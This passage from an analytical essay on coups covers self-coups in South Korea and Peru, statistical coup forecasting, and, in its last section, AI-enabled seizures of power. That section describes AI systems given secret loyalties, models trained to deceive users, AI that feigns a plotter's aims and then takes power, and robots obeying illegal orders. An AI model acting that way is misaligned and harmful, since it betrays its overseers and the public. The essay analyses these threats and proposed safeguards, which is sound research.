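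The presidents had similar motives, so the difference in outcome lies mainly in ability. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, notes that Yoon had loyalists in crucial military command posts and argues that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. The vote count supports this view, since ending martial law takes 151 votes in the 300-member Assembly and the motion would have failed if the blockade had kept out 40 more lawmakers. Military backing is therefore probably necessary for this kind of self-coup but not sufficient, because Yoon's commanders could send soldiers to the Assembly but the soldiers did not stop enough lawmakers from entering.

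Yoon had also done little to secure civilian support. Chin and Wright consider it very unusual that he seems to have acted without first getting the agreement of his party's leaders. Several participants in his meeting with ministers just before the declaration testified that he told them of his decision instead of asking their advice. Consulting so little may have kept the plan secret, but it left him without allies in the Assembly. South Korea's earlier self-coups, by Park Chung-hee in 1972 and Chun Doo-hwan in 1980, both succeeded, so no permanent feature of the country prevents a self-coup from succeeding.

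Fujimori's self-coup gave him eight more years in office. Under the 1993 constitution he won a second term in 1995, and his allies in Congress then passed a law of "authentic interpretation" that let him run again in 2000. His government collapsed that year amid corruption and human rights scandals, and he fled to Japan.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and in February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. He has appealed, and prosecutors want the death penalty. The appeal court will rule on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). A separate seven-year sentence is final. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that it covers violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using presidential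 security forces to resist arrest. The Supreme Court has also upheld his acquittal on a perjury charge, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges* (2026).

The newest ruling concerns the months before martial law. Prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for declaring it. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that the Seoul High Court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. Former defence minister Kim Yong-hyun also received 23 years, and former counterintelligence commander Yeo In-hyung received ten. The sentences for Kim and Yeo may do more to prevent another attempt than Yoon's, because a future president will need people in their positions to cooperate.

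### Whether the gradual route needs less ability

Gradual aggrandizement requires less ability at any one moment because failure is less damaging. If a court strikes down a law that extends a president's powers, he is still president and can try something else. A failed self-coup, by contrast, nearly always ends the leader's career. Chin and Wright know of only one elected leader who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup and finished his term. He was Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, who had to accept an early election in which he could not stand.

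Suppose a president has a 0.50 chance of success whichever method he chooses. With the values used earlier, a self-coup requires a chance of 0.67, so he does not attempt one. If a single legal step gains him only 2 when it succeeds but loses him only 1 when it fails, it requires a chance of 1 / (2 + 1), or 0.33, so he takes it. Small steps also give his opponents no obvious moment to act together, much as a dictator's allies tolerate ambiguous moves in Svolik's model. By contrast, Yoon's opponents across the country all learned from his late-night broadcast, at the same time, that they needed to resist.

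But the gradual route requires years of cooperation from a different set of people. A president needs a majority in the legislature, judges who will approve his laws, and enough votes to stay in office. Hern and Jacob, in *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, identified 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which an incumbent who was eroding democracy, or his party, sought another term. The incumbent side lost 30 of them. It lost 41 per cent of the contests in countries that were still democracies and only 16 per cent in those that had become autocracies. Incumbents are therefore most at risk in the early stages, although the figures omit those who avoided defeat by cancelling the election.

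In *Not Too Unrealistic a Future of Liberal Democracy*, Lee treats South Korea's crisis as a departure from the slow erosion of democracy typical of recent years. Yoon's lack of a legislative majority may explain the difference. Neither he nor Fujimori could get new powers through the legislature, but each had generals who would obey him. A president too weak in the legislature to take power slowly may therefore choose to seize it suddenly. The two methods depend on different institutions, so it would be a mistake to rank them by how much ability they need.

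### Whether to call it a coup

Marsteintredet and Malamud, whom Zhu cites, find the word "self-coup" misleading because it suggests that leaders act against themselves. Other writers have added judicial, electoral and slow-motion coups. A broader objection is that the word loses its meaning if it covers everything a power-hungry incumbent does. Zhu's rules carry this risk because they treat any election in which the incumbent wins more than 90 per cent of the vote as a sign of an autocoup, so an event can qualify even if no troops are deployed. Svolik's results are another reason for caution, since a model that combined incumbents' takeovers with military coups would average over different causes.

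Zhu replies that milder words such as "takeover" hide the illegality, and that coups and autocoups both break the constitutional rules on how long a leader governs. This is a good argument for keeping the word "coup" for sudden, illegal seizures like Fujimori's, in which officers must decide within hours whose orders to follow, as in any other coup. The argument is much weaker when a legislature passes a change to term limits and a court approves it. Baturo and Tolstrup's "incumbent takeover" suits research that covers both cases, because it specifies who gained power without implying that soldiers were involved or that anyone broke the law.

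## How well the models forecast coup attempts

Forecasters try to identify which countries will have a coup attempt, usually in the next six months or year. A model can explain past coups well and still forecast badly, because it also fits coincidences, such as a predictor that happened to be high before a few coups in the 1970s. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) cite evidence that statistically significant predictors can add little to a model's forecasts, while some that are not significant add a lot. Forecasters also need data from before the coup attempt, so they can't use a government crisis that began the same day.

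### Scoring a forecast

The usual remedy is out-of-sample testing, in which the forecaster builds the model on one part of the existing data and scores it on the rest (Goldsmith and Butcher 2017). For coups it makes sense to divide the data by date, for instance by training the model on the years up to 2006 and testing it on later years.

Suppose four of 150 countries have an attempt in a given year, and a model's watchlist of 30 countries includes three of the four.

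| | Attempt | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Not on the watchlist | 1 | 119 | 120 |
| Total | 4 | 146 | 150 |

The list's recall, the share of attempts it identifies, is 3 in 4, or 75 per cent. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, is 3 in 30, or 10 per cent. Picking countries at random would be correct 4 times in 150, or about 2.7 per cent of the time, so the list's precision is nearly four times that of random selection.

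Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these forecasts, because the watchlist would score 81 per cent while a forecaster who never issued a warning would score 97 per cent. The model in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* was right in 99.2 per cent of the country-months in its test, but a forecaster who never issued a warning would have been right in 99.8 per cent.

Most forecasters therefore report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots recall against the share of countries without an attempt that are wrongly flagged, for every possible watchlist length. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case with an attempt above a randomly chosen case without one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The watchlist above implies an AUC of roughly 0.8, about what real coup models achieve.

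Precision, unlike the AUC, depends on how common attempts are. If attempts fell to two a year and the model ranked countries as well as before, only about one warning in twenty would be right.

Forecasts are well calibrated if attempts occur about as often as predicted, for example after about 10 per cent of the forecasts that give a 10 per cent risk. Doubling every probability would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) forecast about five attempts worldwide that year, but thought this was probably too high because the recent average was two to four. The highest risk they gave any country was 12 per cent, for Burundi.

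Calibration is hardest to check where the risk is very low. Ward and Beger gave the United States a risk of about 2 per cent, partly because its infant mortality is high for a rich country. An earlier model by the political scientist Jay Ulfelder gave it 0.15 per cent, according to The Dish's *Calculating The Coup Odds* (2014). The first figure implies one attempt every 50 years on average, and the second implies one every 670. A test covering only a decade or two could not show which is closer.

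### Ulfelder's annual lists

Ulfelder published coup forecasts for each year from 2012 to 2015. According to *Madagascar in the Top 5!... in 2013 Coup Risk Estimates* (2013), they drew attention because two of his ten riskiest countries for 2012, Guinea-Bissau and Mali, had coups that year. A Guardian article archived by News Sniffer quotes Ulfelder's explanation that most of the top 20 for 2012 were poor countries with partly democratic governments, and that all of the top eight had recently had coup attempts.

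Egypt ranked only 48th on the 2013 list, and its army overthrew President Morsi that July. *Predicting the coups of 2014* (Murphy, 2014) quotes Ulfelder as explaining that Egypt would have been in the top 30 if his data had counted Hosni Mubarak's removal in 2011 as a coup. The coding of one disputed event can therefore determine whether a country gets a warning two years later.

For 2014 Ulfelder expected nearly 80 per cent of the countries with attempts to be in the top fifth of his ranking. Thailand, where the army took power in May, was tenth. The top seven were Guinea, Madagascar, Mali, Equatorial Guinea, Niger, Guinea-Bissau and Sudan. All except Equatorial Guinea had at least one coup or attempt between 2020 and 2025. The seven include three of the four countries with attempts in late 2025 and 2026; the fourth is Benin. The ranking evidently measures something lasting about these countries,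 since it was made for one year and still identifies the right ones more than a decade later, but it gives little help in predicting when an attempt will happen.

Ulfelder warned that the available data could not sort countries finely by risk. In 2012 he also reported on a tournament between forecasting methods (quoted in The Monkey Cage, 2012). When the participants used the same theory and data, most methods gave similar forecasts. They were good at separating high-risk countries from low-risk ones up to two years ahead, but "none was very precise".

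### Whether a country is at risk, and when

Beger, Dorff and Ward also tried to forecast timing, using split-population duration models, which assume that some countries, such as Canada, are practically immune. One equation uses mainly slow-changing conditions, such as income, to estimate whether a country is at risk. A second uses mainly monthly counts of protests, threats and clashes in news reports to estimate how soon an event will come if the country is at risk.

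Let π be the chance that a country is at risk, S the chance that a country at risk would have stayed quiet for as long as this one has, and h the chance that a country at risk has an event this month after staying quiet until now. The forecast for the month is then

h × πS / (πS + 1 − π)

The fraction is the updated chance that the country is at risk at all. If π is 0.5, S is 0.25 and h is 0.01, the fraction is 0.20 and the forecast is 0.2 per cent. A long period without a coup attempt lowers the forecast because it suggests that the country is immune.

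The forecasts cover irregular leadership changes, a wider category than coups. Classic military coups made up about 35 per cent of these changes and mass protests another 38 per cent. Beger and colleagues built seven models on different themes, trained them on data from March 2001 to December 2009, and used the next 28 months to set each model's weight. The model of contagion between neighbouring countries received about two-thirds of the weight. This is compatible with Miller and colleagues' finding that protests are contagious but coups are not, because the forecasts cover leadership changes of both kinds.

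The combined model had an AUC of 0.839 on monthly data from May 2012 to March 2014, and 0.959 after the researchers grouped the months into years. Both scores are uncertain because the test period contained only eight months with an event. At the warning threshold they chose, the model caught about a quarter of events, and about half of its warnings came within six months of an event.

Their forecast for April to September 2014, delivered two weeks before the coup and based on data up to March, ranked Thailand fifth. Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), published on the day of the coup, included a version that ranked it fourth, under the words "We predicted this event". The forecast was a useful warning, but "predicted" is too strong for a probability of 6 per cent. Bosnia and Herzegovina, at 19 per cent, had no irregular change in those months.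 The probabilities for the top 20 countries add up to about 1.2, so one event among them is what we would expect if the model were well calibrated, but a somewhat worse model could easily have had the same result.

### CoupCast

CoupCast, which began at the non-profit One Earth Future, produced a monthly forecast for every country. In 2019, The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called it perhaps the most rigorous quantitative forecast of its kind. It used more than 70 predictors, according to The Conversation's *Guinea-Bissau election inspires optimism but there are still big risks*. *Predicting Regime Change* describes how CoupCast's developers combined a random forest with a set of regressions. They trained the regressions on data from 1950–1974 to forecast 1975, then added a year of data to forecast 1976, and so on to the present. This imitates real forecasting well, though the whole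 dataset contained only about 600 coup events.

The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018. Will next year be so stable?* (2018) reports that CoupCast gave an 88 per cent chance of at least one coup somewhere in the world in 2018, and none happened. This one miss is no evidence of a bad model, because events given an 88 per cent chance should fail to happen about one time in eight. For 2019 CoupCast put the chance at 81 per cent, and Sudan's army removed Omar al-Bashir that April. But worldwide forecasts are a weak test, because anyone who knew the average number of attempts in recent years could have made similar ones.

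Forecasts for single countries are more informative. CoupCast flagged Chad and Mali in 2021, and both had coups. IGCC's *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali* notes that CoupCast also showed a significant risk in Mali in May 2022, when the junta announced that it had stopped an attempt. Observers doubted the announcement because nobody had seen troops move, so the forecast can hardly count as a success.

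One Earth Future's director came to doubt that CoupCast's forecasts could affect policy, and the project moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. Its public estimates end in August 2021. Powell, who now directs the project, planned to relaunch it in spring 2025.

The director's doubt is reasonable if governments expect a forecast to justify drastic action. Suppose an embassy loses 5 units if a coup catches it unprepared, and uses 1 unit to move its staff out beforehand. If a warning has a 10 per cent chance of being right, moving the staff prevents an expected loss of only 0.5 units, so they should stay. But the same warning easily justifies a closer look at the country's army if that uses 0.1 units.

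### The IMF and LSE models

Cebotari and colleagues at the IMF ranked 192 countries by coup risk. Their 25 riskiest countries included nine of the ten that had coups in 2020–2022, while a random 25 would have included one or two. The researchers did not name the other 16 because such predictions are sensitive, so outsiders cannot check whether those warnings were reasonable.

The ranking also benefited somewhat from hindsight. It averages each country's forecasts for the three years, and each forecast uses data from the year before. Mali's first coup was in August 2020, so the country's forecasts for 2021 and 2022 already reflected that coup. Cebotari and colleagues acknowledge that the model captures lasting differences between countries more than changes over time.

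Their AUC is the table's highest yearly score for coup attempts. The 2017 scores come from Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017), a technical account of Ward and Beger's forecasts, and the 2020 scores come from the same team's later model.

| Forecast | Event | Test period | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beger and colleagues, monthly | Irregular leadership change | May 2012–March 2014 | 0.839 |
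| Beger and colleagues, yearly | Irregular leadership change | May 2012–March 2014 | 0.959 |
| Predictive Heuristics, 2017 | Coup attempt | 2007–2016 | 0.806 |
| Predictive Heuristics, 2020 | Coup attempt | 2010–2019 | 0.810 |
| Cebotari and colleagues | Coup attempt | 2020–2022 | 0.878 |

These scores do not show that forecasting has improved, because the models were tested on different events in different years. The 2020 model was also scored on precision, the share of warnings that prove correct. Its precision, roughly averaged over watchlists of every length, is 0.047, compared with 0.012 for random guessing. That is about four times as high, as in the illustrative watchlist, but most of the warnings are still false.

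The most recent project, *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* (2026), is by four master's students at the London School of Economics and covers 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Military influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next one. A coup in the past five years raised the predicted risk by about 10 percentage points. Growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own.

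Growth can affect coup risk and still add little to a forecast, so this result need not contradict the extreme bounds analysis by Gassebner and colleagues, which found growth to be a robust predictor. If a bad recession raises a country's risk from 4 to 5 per cent, while military influence separates countries at 1 per cent from countries at 15 per cent, the forecast will depend mostly on military influence. Military influence is also partly a record of past coups, since juntas put officers in government, so it is better at showing where coups happen than at explaining why they began there.

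The students' model gave Burkina Faso a high risk in 2022, when the country had two coups, because nine of the ten most similar past cases had also led to coups. It missed the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of government buildings in Brasília in January 2023. The students attribute both misses to the limits of structural data, which cannot capture political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms. But Powell and Thyne's rules would exclude the first event, and Powell has argued against calling the second a coup attempt, so missing them would not be a fault in a model of military takeovers.

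The students' treatment of Haiti in 2024 is harder to accept. They report that the country's predicted probability was "relatively low", at about 0.3, but 1.57 standard deviations above Haiti's average, and that a coup followed within weeks. In early 2024, armed gangs attacked prisons and the airport in the capital while Prime Minister Ariel Henry was abroad, and in March he agreed to resign. The gangs were not part of the state, so this was not a coup attempt by this report's definition. The students used the Cline Center's data, which can include attempts by outsiders, as Cebotari and colleagues point out.

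A calibrated probability of 0.3 would be an alarming forecast, more than twice the highest risk Ward and Beger gave any country in 2017. If the students regard 0.3 as low, their probabilities are probably far too high. And if each country's risk is normally distributed around its average, about nine of 150 countries will be at least 1.57 standard deviations above their average in any year. Comparing a country with its own past is sensible because it might help forecast when a coup attempt will happen, but one case chosen afterwards cannot show that it works.

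### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

For the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, 95 people made 838 forecasts covering a six-month period in 2025. Their final combined estimate was a 28 per cent chance. Soldiers then took power in Madagascar in October. At the pace of the 2010s, when sub-Saharan Africa had about one successful coup a year, the chance of at least one in six months would have been about 40 per cent. Two years without a successful coup on the continent may have influenced the forecasters. Their task was much easier than forecasting coups by country, as the models do.

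There seems to be no published record of language models forecasting coup attempts country by country for either year. Testing them on past coups is difficult because a model's training data may include the outcome. A model asked in 2026 to forecast Madagascar's coup, for example, might draw on reports of the coup itself. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes this leakage as a persistent problem in geopolitical forecasting, and cites research showing that instructing a model to answer as if the outcome were unknown does not reliably solve it.

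The same paper cites a 2024 benchmark on which language models did much worse than expert human forecasters, but models have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to current ones. A fair test would be to ask a model in January for the probability of a coup attempt in each country that year, publish the list, and score it in December. Even a very good forecaster would need several years of such lists to demonstrate its skill, because there are so few attempts each year. Language models might predict timing better than models based on yearly statistics, since they can read daily reports of dismissals and barracks disputes that those statistics leave out, though they would still lack any information the plotters kept secret.

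### Whether separating disposition from ability helps

A model can forecast coup attempts from the combined effect of disposition and ability, without separating the two. In the earlier example, country A had angry but weak officers and country B had calmer but stronger ones, and both had four attempts per hundred years. A forecast of 4 per cent a year is right for both, and knowing how disposition and ability differed between them would not improve it as long as nothing changed.

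Predictive Heuristics reports that forecasting successful and failed coups separately was slightly less accurate than modelling attempts directly. For 2017, Beger and Ward estimated the two risks separately and then combined them. For Turkey, they put the risk of a successful coup at 4 per cent and of a failed one at 6 per cent, which gives 1 − 0.96 × 0.94, or about 10 per cent, for any attempt. They kept the separate estimates because these also indicate how an attempt would probably end. In Syria, failure was about four times as likely as success. Beger and Ward decided against a two-stage model like Powell's because about 300 attempts are too few to build and test the second stage.

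This does not quite test the distinction, since success and failure each depend on both disposition and ability. The forecasters also left out most of the variables that researchers use to measure disposition and ability, including spending per soldier and the number of rival forces, because too many values were missing. LSE's strongest predictors do not separate the two either. The students point out that a recent coup is evidence both that officers want power and that they can take it.

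Theory about ability has helped forecasters choose what to measure. Beger and Ward included mobile phone and internet use because, as Singh argues, plotters need to make others believe that they have already won, which is harder when they cannot control the news. Coup attempts became rarer as phones and the internet spread, but anything else that rose steadily from the late 1990s would match that decline equally well.

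The distinction between disposition and ability should matter most when conditions change in ways not covered by past data. A model that learned only the average risk would miss the danger of a weaker guard in country A or a pay cut in country B. Baker and colleagues designed their model for such cases. They note that the long decline in attempts could reflect stronger regimes, weaker incentives or changes in what people know. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because incentives could return quickly in a crisis, while strong institutions might last. So far, though, the distinction has improved explanations of coups more than forecasts.

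## Whether advanced AI changes ability, disposition or both

Every coup forecasting model in use is based on coups that depended on human soldiers. Advanced AI may weaken that dependence. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, that it could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. An AI-enabled coup, in this sense, is a seizure of power in which advanced AI does work that would otherwise need many human supporters. No coup dataset contains one, so the case for expecting them rests on reasoning about what plotters need.

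### The argument, premise by premise

Anyone who seizes or holds power needs soldiers to move, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. Forethought regards people's reluctance to obey illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power to a more democratic one.

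The second premise is that AI will become good enough to replace these people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mean systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job. They estimate that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of copies. When they wrote, they thought AI was still too limited to help much with a coup, but it has advanced so quickly since then that their assessment is a poor guide to late 2026.

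They then argue that the replacements might obey one person or a small group. An army or a government might openly train its systems to obey its leader. Suppose a country under threat of war buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that they follow his orders. The makers train them to obey both him and the law, but nobody settles which takes priority. The robots may then carry out an illegal order.

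A developer might also build a secret loyalty into an AI system, so that it appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. Forethought worries most about executives of AI companies, who could have one generation of AI pass the loyalty on to the next with few human engineers left to notice. By 2025 researchers had trained models to deceive users about the models' intentions, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover. Finally, a few people might keep the strongest AI to themselves. It could help them plan, persuade and attack computer systems even if the army had not automated anything.

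Plotters might need to control only part of an automated military. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. Davidson told AXRP that 10 per cent of an automated force could suffice if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The same plot would fail if the designers had built the other 90 per cent to defend the legislature.

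Once in power, the winner could replace striking workers with machines, and eventually his own allies too. This possibility matters because unpopular juntas have often had to compromise with the society they govern.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes much the same argument, with a company executive and a few trusted researchers as the plotters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) repeats it and refers readers to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, but neither work adds separate evidence.

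Many of these events would not count as coups under Powell and Thyne's rules. Of the three groups that Forethought considers most likely to act, only military officials clearly fit the definition. A head of state who seizes extra power carries out a self-coup, and a company executive is outside the state. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) similarly treats AI systems as possible contributors to a coup but does not count coordination among them as a coup. Standard coup data could therefore miss most AI-enabled seizures of power.

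### Twenty helpers or two

A calculation shows why the number of helpers might matter. Suppose a plot needs twenty people, each of whom independently complies with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them comply is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. If AI does the work of eighteen of them, the chance that the other two comply is 0.81.

But it is a poor assumption that helpers comply independently of one another, because coups are coordination games in which officers try to join the side they expect to win. Suppose five out of six coup attempts look likely to succeed, and each helper complies with probability 0.98 in those cases and 0.50 in the others. The average is still 0.90.

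| How helpers decide | All of 20 comply | Both of 2 comply |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Partly by whether the coup looks like winning | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| All the same way | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Replacing eighteen helpers makes the plot nearly seven times as likely to hold together in the first row and one and a half times as likely in the middle row. It makes no difference in the last row.

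The calculation also assumes that a single refusal ends the plot. If the plot could survive with sixteen of the twenty helpers, the chance of getting enough help would be 0.96, even if each person decided independently. Both assumptions are more reasonable while plotters are still recruiting, because they approach people separately and in secret. Each person then has little idea what the others will do, and one who refuses can go to the police. AI that replaces helpers would therefore be most useful for keeping a plot secret. It would be less useful to plotters who already control the capital and need others to accept that they have won.

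Machines that run the same software act even less independently of one another than soldiers do. A thousand identical robots will probably all obey an order or all refuse it, so automating a regiment turns many decisions into roughly one. This helps a plotter if the software obeys him, but if the software is well designed to refuse such orders, the whole regiment would stop at once.

### Which terms of the inequality would move

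AI could change any term in the plotter's inequality: the chance of success (p), the prize (V), the penalty for failure (C) or the value of the status quo (S). The values in the table are illustrative.

| What changes | p | V | C | S | Threshold | Attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| Machines replace soldiers who might refuse | 0.75 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.67 | Yes |
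| The winner can expect to rule twice as long | 0.60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| A failed attempt is easier to deny | 0.60 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| An officer expects a machine to replace him | 0.60 | 10 | 20 | −8 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Machines improve the odds but may turn on the winner | 0.75 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0.95 | No |

In the second row, better odds turn an actor who would not attempt a coup into one who would, without changing his motives or his threshold. An observer who saw a law-abiding president suddenly close the legislature might think he had become more ambitious, when he had only gained forces that would obey him. Forethought expects that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they found themselves able to. If so, limiting ability could prevent most attempts.

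AI could also increase the value of the prize. Raising a ruler's probability of keeping power each year from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the expected time in office from about ten years to twenty. Forethought suggests that a coup leader with loyal AI might rule indefinitely and, in the country with the most advanced AI, might dominate the rest of the world. If V were 1,000, the threshold would be about 0.02, so the plotter would accept a 98 per cent chance of prison or death.

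Hardly anyone would take that bet, which suggests that V does not grow in proportion to the years or territory a ruler gains. Some people do not want to rule at all, and AI would not give them a reason to. A larger prize should matter mostly to people who already want power badly, and nobody knows how many of them will be able to use advanced AI.

The prize could also shrink because, as Forethought points out, a plotter might rely on AI systems that only pretend to share his aims and later seize power themselves. The last row of the table is based on a 30 per cent chance of this and the assumption that it leaves the winner as badly off as a failed plotter, so V is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. That would deter a plotter who took the danger seriously, but ambitious people may tend to dismiss it.

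Advanced AI could raise or lower C. A president who takes power through many small administrative decisions can deny attempting anything. But software can keep logs, and a complete record of his instructions would be better evidence than a frightened colonel's memory.

Several changes would lower S. Officers whose units are about to be automated would have the same reason to act early as officers who see their ruler building a rival force. A leader may also find the status quo less attractive if he thinks his opponents could seize power with AI first. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, imagines leaders responding to this danger by putting allies in charge of AI companies. The commenter offers this as a possibility to consider rather than a prediction, but fear of a rival's coup is a familiar motive for staging one's own.

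Forethought adds that job losses and new political conflicts over AI could create the kind of turmoil that earlier research links to coups. Governments that live on taxes from AI companies might also depend less on their citizens, as some oil-rich governments do.

The case that advanced AI changes ability is stronger than the case that it changes disposition. If machines can do a soldier's job and will obey one person, that person needs fewer willing soldiers. The effects on disposition depend on what particular people want and fear, and some would make people more willing to attempt a coup while others would make them less willing. AI would also give the ability to people who have never had it, such as company executives. Research on officers' grievances is little help in predicting what those people would do with it.

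### Using AI to find plotters

Rulers can also use AI, and it may help them more than it helps plotters. Surveillance used to need many loyal people. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2020) cites an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens. A modern dictatorship can buy the technology abroad and train a small group of officials to run it. The paper found that digital repression, which includes censorship and online surveillance, lowers the risk of protest. Dictatorships that used more of it also lasted longer, but the relationship was small and not statistically significant.

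Those results concern the public more than the elite, though Frantz and colleagues also describe how rulers can monitor insiders. China, for example, often leaves posts about local corruption uncensored so that the central government can watch its own officials. But finding a corrupt mayor is much easier than finding a colonel who is hiding a conspiracy. The reduction in protest may still protect rulers indirectly, since large protests in the capital make coup attempts more likely.

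Older forms of surveillance provide better evidence about coups. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town* examines political officers, whom dictators place inside military units to watch for disloyalty. These officers may be very good at preventing coups but largely helpless if plotters achieve surprise. *La surveillance, un instrument d'évitement de l'intrusion militaire* (2025) attributes Cameroon's lack of military intervention mainly to effective surveillance of soldiers and of the politicians who might give them a pretext to intervene. Other rulers watched their armies closely and still fell, so one country's record cannot show how often surveillance works.

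*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes the main case against AI surveillance. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a cut-off for flagging people, and lowering it to miss fewer real threats means flagging more innocent people, who then have a grievance. In the paper's example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It catches most of the ten but wrongly flags thousands of others.

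Coup plotters are easier to search for than dissidents, because few people are in a position to stage a coup. The table compares their example with a search of the 2,000 officers who might matter in a capital. The figures are for a hypothetical system that flags 99 per cent of real threats and 1 per cent of everyone else.

| Who the system scans | Real threats | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
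|---|---|---|---|
| A million citizens | 10 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 officers, with a plot under way | 10 | About 20 | 33% |
| 2,000 officers, with no plot | 0 | 20 | 0% |

A list of thirty officers that includes ten plotters would be extremely valuable to a ruler. But in most years there is no serious plot, and the system still flags twenty loyal commanders. If he arrests them, other officers learn that loyalty does not protect them. He would do better to investigate quietly, which requires investigators he can trust.

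Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they also argue that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, a scan of a million people would produce about ten false alarms. Their other two objections are harder to overcome. People who know that a system is watching them change their behaviour, for example by leaving their phones at home, so data from last year's plots may not fit this year's. Officials also distort the data by hiding trouble or inventing threats, depending on what the ruler wants to hear.

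They cite the Iranian uprising of January 2026, when street cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting. The government survived through extreme violence. Surveillance had not replaced its most important helpers, the armed men, including foreign militias, who would obey orders to use that violence.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) recommends judging the technology by how governments and opponents respond to each other. The same approach applies to coups. If plotters expect AI to read their messages, they may recruit fewer people and meet in person, which would make the plot harder to detect but also weaker.

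Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) reports a study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network that found eleven African governments had spent more than two billion dollars on AI-powered surveillance. The figure does not show how much was spent on monitoring soldiers, and whoever runs such a system also gains power over the ruler. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that AI increases what the state can do but leaves the person in charge dependent on agents and suppliers. Rulers therefore face the same guardianship dilemma with a software company or an intelligence chief as they do with a general.

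### Rival systems and other checks

A plotter gains little from AI if everyone else has AI that is just as good. Forethought accepts this and therefore recommends sharing strong capabilities among many independent groups. It worries that rising costs, government secrecy and faster progress at the leading company could concentrate them instead. Sharing has the drawback of giving more people the means to attempt a coup. But a coup requires others to give way, and they have less reason to if they can detect the plotters' false claims and defend their own networks.

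Forethought also recommends that armies buy their AI from several suppliers. This resembles counterbalancing with a presidential guard, but a guard has its own reason to resist a coup, since the new ruler may disband it, while a robot will resist only if its designers have trained it to.

Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of having built in a secret loyalty. With one supplier, the chance that the whole force is compromised is 5 per cent. With two, it falls to 0.25 per cent, but the chance that at least part of the force is compromised rises to nearly 10 per cent. If part of the force is enough for a coup, as Davidson believes, a second supplier could raise the risk of a coup unless its machines actively oppose the others.

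The suppliers must also be independent of one another. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes this as a hitting-set question of whether one coalition controls something that each route to recovery depends on. Suppose a government could regain control of its systems through the courts, the army's engineers or a second supplier. If all three rely on the same company's data centres, whoever controls that company can block them all.

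Other proposed checks include training AI to obey the law, logging how company executives use their own systems, letting outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and giving nobody sole command of enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these. It argues, however, that he could not change a supplier's terms of service on his own, and that removing a safeguard is harder to justify once it exists and imposes little burden. This seems right for opportunists, but a determined president with a majority in the legislature could probably remove most of these checks legally.

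### Fewer officers' coups, more self-coups

AI could make coups by officers rarer while making self-coups easier. Davidson told AXRP that the first effect of AI is to make self-coups more plausible. An executive with much better AI than his opponents would have an advantage in the long struggle with courts and legislators. He would also need fewer people to carry out his policies, so he could worry less about whether his reasons convinced them.

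The armed forces are the extreme case. Davidson thinks a US president who attempted a self-coup would get little help from soldiers, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be. But he suggests that current law might allow military robots that simply obey the commander-in-chief. An incumbent also approves the purchase of such robots and directs the intelligence services. Officers would lose the troops on which their power depends. In the inequality, automation would therefore lower p for officers and raise it for the incumbent.

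An army that is halfway through automation has many officers who still command troops but know they will soon lose that command. Coups by officers might therefore become more common before they become rarer.

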